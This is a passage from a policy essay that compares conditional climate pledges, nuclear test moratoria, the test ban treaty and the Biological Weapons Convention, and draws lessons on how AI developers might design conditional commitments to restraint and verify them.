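| PBL, a Dutch government research agency | 8 to 9 per cent | 11 to 12 per cent |

The UN figures cover 127 pledges by 154 parties that produce 71 per cent of global emissions, according to Press Trust of India's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). The conditional targets add about three percentage points to the cuts, both in the UN figures and in PBL's *The new NDCs for 2035*. This is a large addition to the unconditional cuts, but still very little compared with what is needed. The world would have to cut emissions by about 60 per cent to have a reasonable chance of limiting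 warming to 1.5°C, and by 37 per cent to stay below 2°C, according to CNA's *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

The three points also assume that the help arrives and that the countries then do what they promised. Countries often don't specify how much money would be enough, so donors can't easily tell what a given sum would achieve. A developing country that misses its conditional target can say it never got enough support, and nobody can refute it.

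The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties accounting for at least 55 per cent of global emissions to take effect, but it has no provision that releases the others if a large member leaves. The United States has now left twice. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme removed the American pledge from its totals, which made the gap between countries' pledges and their policies look smaller though neither had improved. Other countries did not leave en masse. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to a draft decision from that month's climate summit (UNFCCC, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision*, 2026).

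### Whether conditional offers draw others in

No one has shown that the EU's offer caused another country to do more. Japan, Norway and New Zealand also made conditional offers before or soon after Copenhagen, so the form of the promise may have spread. But it's hard to find a government that raised its target to obtain the EU's extra cut.

The EU's offer was probably too small to persuade other large emitters. The extra cut it promised, ten per cent of its 1990 emissions, was about 0.56 billion tonnes, or roughly 1 per cent of what the world emitted in 2010. China or the United States would have had to restructure much of its energy system to secure that reduction. In the experiment by Helland, Hovi and Sælen, a leader's conditional promise helped only when it made a substantial difference to the followers.

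Voters may not think conditionally about climate policy either. For *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Tingley and Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same, but considerable support for economic sanctions against heavy polluters, especially ones that had broken a treaty.

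Aklin and Mildenberger go further in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), arguing that governments adopt or reject climate policies mainly because of domestic conflict between the industries and voters who would gain and those who would lose. If so, politicians who cite other countries' inaction are often making an excuse for a decision they would have made anyway. This account fits the EU's record in the 1990s, when it met its target although the United States did not reciprocate, and Australia's in 2014, when the government refused to do more although others had met its condition.

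A conditional offer could still be effective if it came from a party whose restraint matters more to the others. Each of the three or four leading AI developers contributes a much larger share of the danger from frontier AI than the emissions covered by the EU's extra ten-point cut contributed to global warming.

### Two moratoria on nuclear tests

Nuclear powers have stopped and restarted testing several times. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would begin in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did not test either. He would renew the suspension each year if the talks made progress and the parties set up an inspection system. Britain made the same offer.

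The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension anyway. At the end of 1959 he said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did. By then the moratorium was little more than separate statements. France, which had joined in neither statement, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government could present this as a test by the Western side.

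On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing with at most two days' warning. It exploded dozens of bombs that autumn, including the largest in history. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had evidently been working on it while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States carried out a small underground test in mid-September but was not ready for a major series until the following April.

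President Kennedy decided never again to offer an uninspected moratorium on nuclear tests. In June 1963, however, he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The two positions are compatible because other countries can detect an atmospheric explosion from its fallout, without inspections. Within eight weeks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground, where detection was harder.

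In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a unilateral moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests. It would begin on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and continue beyond the end of the year if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and couldn't be sure of detecting Soviet cheating. Gorbachev nevertheless extended the moratorium several times, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. He finally announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union did so later that month.

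Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing for 18 months, and the United States had not done the same. But he did make progress on verification. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site, which gave a private organisation access that American officials had sought for decades. This weakened the argument that the Soviet Union would never allow monitoring on its territory, and in 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites.

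### A release clause that nobody used

Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing again in October 1991, and this time the Americans responded. In 1992, Congress passed a law that suspended American tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly to check safety, until 30 September 1996 and prohibited any after that. The prohibition would lapse if another state tested after that date.

The United States never carried out the 15 permitted tests. In July 1993, President Clinton extended the suspension on the understanding that no other country would test. China tested that October. Clinton had the test site prepare for a possible resumption but extended the suspension anyway. In May 1998, India and Pakistan tested several bombs. Under the wording of the law, this ended the prohibition, but the United States has not tested since 23 September 1992.

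The clause allowed the United States to resume testing but didn't require it to. Once the prohibition lapsed, a president still needed a reason to test, and there wasn't much of one. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China (Lendon, 2026, *Good news*), so a new round of testing would have helped its rivals catch up. The United States was also developing computer simulations and laboratory experiments that could keep its existing bombs reliable.

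### A treaty that needs 44 named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, but it is still not in force. It can enter into force only after all 44 states listed in its minimum participation clause ratify it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

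The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) gives the position at the end of August 2026. The treaty had 179 parties, including its latest, Tonga, but nine of the 44 were missing:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

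Negotiators made the test ban treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by all 44 listed states because several nuclear powers didn't want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the treaty doesn't let other countries make up for one that stays out. If each of the 44 had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent.

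Each state's chance of ratifying depends on the others, which makes it less likely that all of them will. The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty in 1999; ratification needed a two-thirds majority. China has little reason to ratify before the United States, or India before China, or Pakistan before India. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring system, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). None of the three would then have to go first, but six other states would still need to ratify.

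Even so, nuclear tests have become rare. Countries carried out more than 2,000 between 1945 and 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea. When Lendon wrote in January 2026, the latest was still North Korea's test of 3 September 2017, and the world had just passed its longest period without a test since 1945.

One reason countries refrain from nuclear testing is that a test would be detected. The monitoring system measures vibrations in the ground, oceans and air and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles. Floyd says it can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. A country that tests can expect others to know within hours, and North Korea's tests led to UN sanctions. The established nuclear powers also had less to learn from testing than they once did, and each knows that its own test would probably lead the others to test. This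 last reason works like a matching clause and doesn't require the treaty to be in force.

The arrangement came under strain in late 2025. Donald Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests and said he had instructed the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Both countries deny this. Vladimir Putin ordered preparations a week later, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that Russia would resume only if the United States did so first. On 31 August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could set off an arms race.

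Russia and the United States each say they will test nuclear weapons only if the other does, but they disagree about whether that has already happened. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but its monitoring system may miss the smallest ones. The treaty provides for inspections of suspicious sites, but only once it is in force. A mistaken accusation could therefore end a moratorium that everyone has kept, and could end a bargain between two AI developers in the same way.

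### Renouncing biological weapons without a condition

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do anything first. He extended the decision to toxins the following February and supported a British proposal for a treaty.

The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It needed only 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

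The American renunciation probably helped bring about the treaty. It removed the suspicion that the United States wanted to restrain others while keeping its own weapons, and the treaty was signed less than two and a half years after the announcement. But the two superpowers were also improving their relations, and they concluded several other arms agreements without a similar renunciation.

The United States also lost little by giving up the weapons. Officials had concluded that biological weapons were unreliable on the battlefield and added almost nothing to the nuclear arsenal. They worried that continued American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon would have had good reason to stop even if no treaty had followed.

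The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, Soviet leaders began to expand their weapons programme behind a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

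Western governments suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. Without inspections, the United States couldn't catch the Soviet Union cheating or prove that it was complying itself.

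Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch determined cheats and might expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and biotechnology companies. AI developers give a similar reason for limiting what outside evaluators can see.

### The cases compared

| Promise | Trigger | Condition on others | Verification | Outcome |
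|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU's 30 per cent offer, 2007 | A global agreement for after 2012 | Comparable cuts by developed countries and adequate ones by advanced developing countries | The EU judged for itself | Never took effect |
| Australia's 15 and 25 per cent, 2009 | Enough action by others | Separate conditions for each level | An independent authority, which could only advise | Target stayed at 5 per cent |
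| Conditional Paris targets | Arrival of support | Money, technology and training | Countries' own reports | About three more percentage points by 2035, if carried out |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Start of the Geneva talks | No tests by the other side | No agreed system | Nearly three years without tests by the three powers, then a sudden end |
| Soviet moratorium, 1985–87 | A date chosen by Gorbachev | The United States had to join for the pause to last | American seismic stations from 1986 | The United States kept testing |
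| US law of 1992 | The end of September 1996 | Lapsed if another state tested | Seismic and other sensors | No American test since 1992, although the condition failed |
| Test ban treaty, 1996 | Ratification by 44 named states | All 44 | A global monitoring system, with inspections only once in force | Not in force, but tests are rare |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | None | None | None | A treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |

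Verification doesn't fully explain which of these promises worked. Everyone could see that the United States kept testing in 1986, but Gorbachev still couldn't persuade it to stop. Detection lets a party respond to a breach, but the other side must also want the bargain. Restraint lasted longest among countries that had little to gain from continuing and knew that others would notice if they did.

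### What a company could borrow

A developer could copy the design of the 1992 American law, which made restraint the default and required someone to decide to end it. If a rival abandoned restraint, the developer's own limit would lapse, but its directors would have to approve resuming by a vote and publish their reasons. Anthropic's matching clause instead makes continuing development the default.

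Australia's experience is a reason to let an outside panel make the final decision rather than only advise. A company can do this more easily than a government because it can bind itself by contract, whereas the next parliament can take back any power a government gives away.

Developers could also arrange verification without waiting for their governments, as the American environmental group and the Soviet scientists did. For example, a Chinese company and an American company might let a university team from each country test a method of monitoring data centres. The companies would probably need official permission, as the Soviet scientists did, but not a treaty.

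Nixon's example is the easiest for developers to follow. A developer can unconditionally give up something dangerous that earns it little, such as training general-purpose models on detailed data about dangerous pathogens. This could make it easier to agree on a common rule, but rivals wouldn't learn much from it about whether the developer would give up something valuable.

A company naming the participants should be wary of a list as long as the test ban treaty's. It could instead name the two or three rivals whose absence would make the effort pointless, and require that the other participants account for a certain share of the industry's computing power.

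The nuclear case differs from AI in several ways. A nuclear test can be detected from the other side of the world, while a training run can look like ordinary use of a data centre. The United States and Russia could stop testing because their existing bombs worked and another test would have added little, but an AI developer and its investors expect its next model to be much better than its last. Few countries have nuclear weapons, and those countries rarely disappear. A new AI company, however, can become a serious competitor within a few years, and a company that has made a promise can run out of money or be taken over by one that hasn't.

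States can also impose sanctions on a state that cheats. If several AI companies jointly refused to deal with one that cheated, a competition authority might well investigate the companies that refused. A company's promise also doesn't bind its government. The Soviet scientists worked on anthrax in civilian laboratories on their government's orders, and a state that wanted a more dangerous AI model could order a company to keep working on it in secret or build one itself.
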